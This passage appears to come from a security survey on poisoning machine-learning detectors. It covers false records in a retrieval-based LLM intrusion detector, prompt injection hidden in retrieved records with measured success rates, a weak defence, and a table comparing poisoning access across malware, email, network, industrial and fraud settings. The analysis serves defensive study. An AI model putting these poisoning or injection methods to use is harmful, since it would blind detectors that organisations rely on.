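In a separate run, one or two false records made no difference. The system retrieves five records for each connection, so a single false one is usually outnumbered by genuine ones. But this test measured average performance, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who wants one particular connection to pass. That attacker could try to fill all five places with near-copies of the traffic they plan to send, which might take only five records.

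An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model inside a record. This changed the verdict in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the model received five records, one of which contained such an instruction, and in 35% to 55% of cases when it received only the altered record.

Apurba and colleagues proposed a defence that ranks suspicious records lower, for example when a record labelled "benign" looks more like an attack. They report that with 30% false records, the defended detector kept 57% of its clean performance, while the undefended detector kept 62%. The defence therefore made detection slightly worse at that level, though it helped a little with 1% false records.

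The detector was also weak before anyone attacked it. On the same connections, a conventional classifier based on decision trees scored 0.678, while the language model scored 0.270. Few organisations would rely on a detector this inaccurate without another one in front of it. The experiment also can't show whether a better retrieval system would resist false records more effectively or find the attacker's records more reliably.

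### The settings compared

The table lists the most plausible access for poisoning in each setting. The counts come from experiments on particular detectors and would differ elsewhere.

| Setting | Most plausible access | Label control | Control of the input at test time | Count needed in tests | Real-world evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware: getting a harmless file flagged | Public interface, through uploads | Indirect, and fairly easy in this direction | Not needed | 5–100 files per target (0.004%–0.06%) | Strong for false alarms caused by altered files; unclear whether a model learned from them |
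| Malware: backdoor | Public interface, or pipeline access through a supplier | Not needed with clean labels | Needed, and the malware author has it | About 100 to 6,000 files (0.1%–1%) | Weak |
| Email | Public interface, through messages and user reports | Partial, through false reports | Spammers have it for their own mail, but not for mail they want to block | About 100 emails (1%) against SpamBayes | Strong for attempts; success unknown |
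| Network intrusion | Foothold on one or more hosts | Indirect, or not needed for an anomaly detector | Usually available | 0.1%–1% of samples for a backdoor; up to about 15% of web requests for a running mean | Weak; experiments only |
| Industrial control | Foothold on a sensor | Not needed | Available through the same sensor | 1–39 stretches of signal | Weak; simulations only |
| Fraud and phishing | Public interface or stolen accounts | Partial, through disputes and reports | Available for the attacker's own payments and pages | Unknown | Moderate for organised false feedback; weak for effects on training |
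| Retrieval-based intrusion detection | Outside feeds or a shared store | Direct, if the system accepts the label supplied | Usually available | No effect from 1–2 records; clear loss from 100 (5%) | Weak; one experiment |
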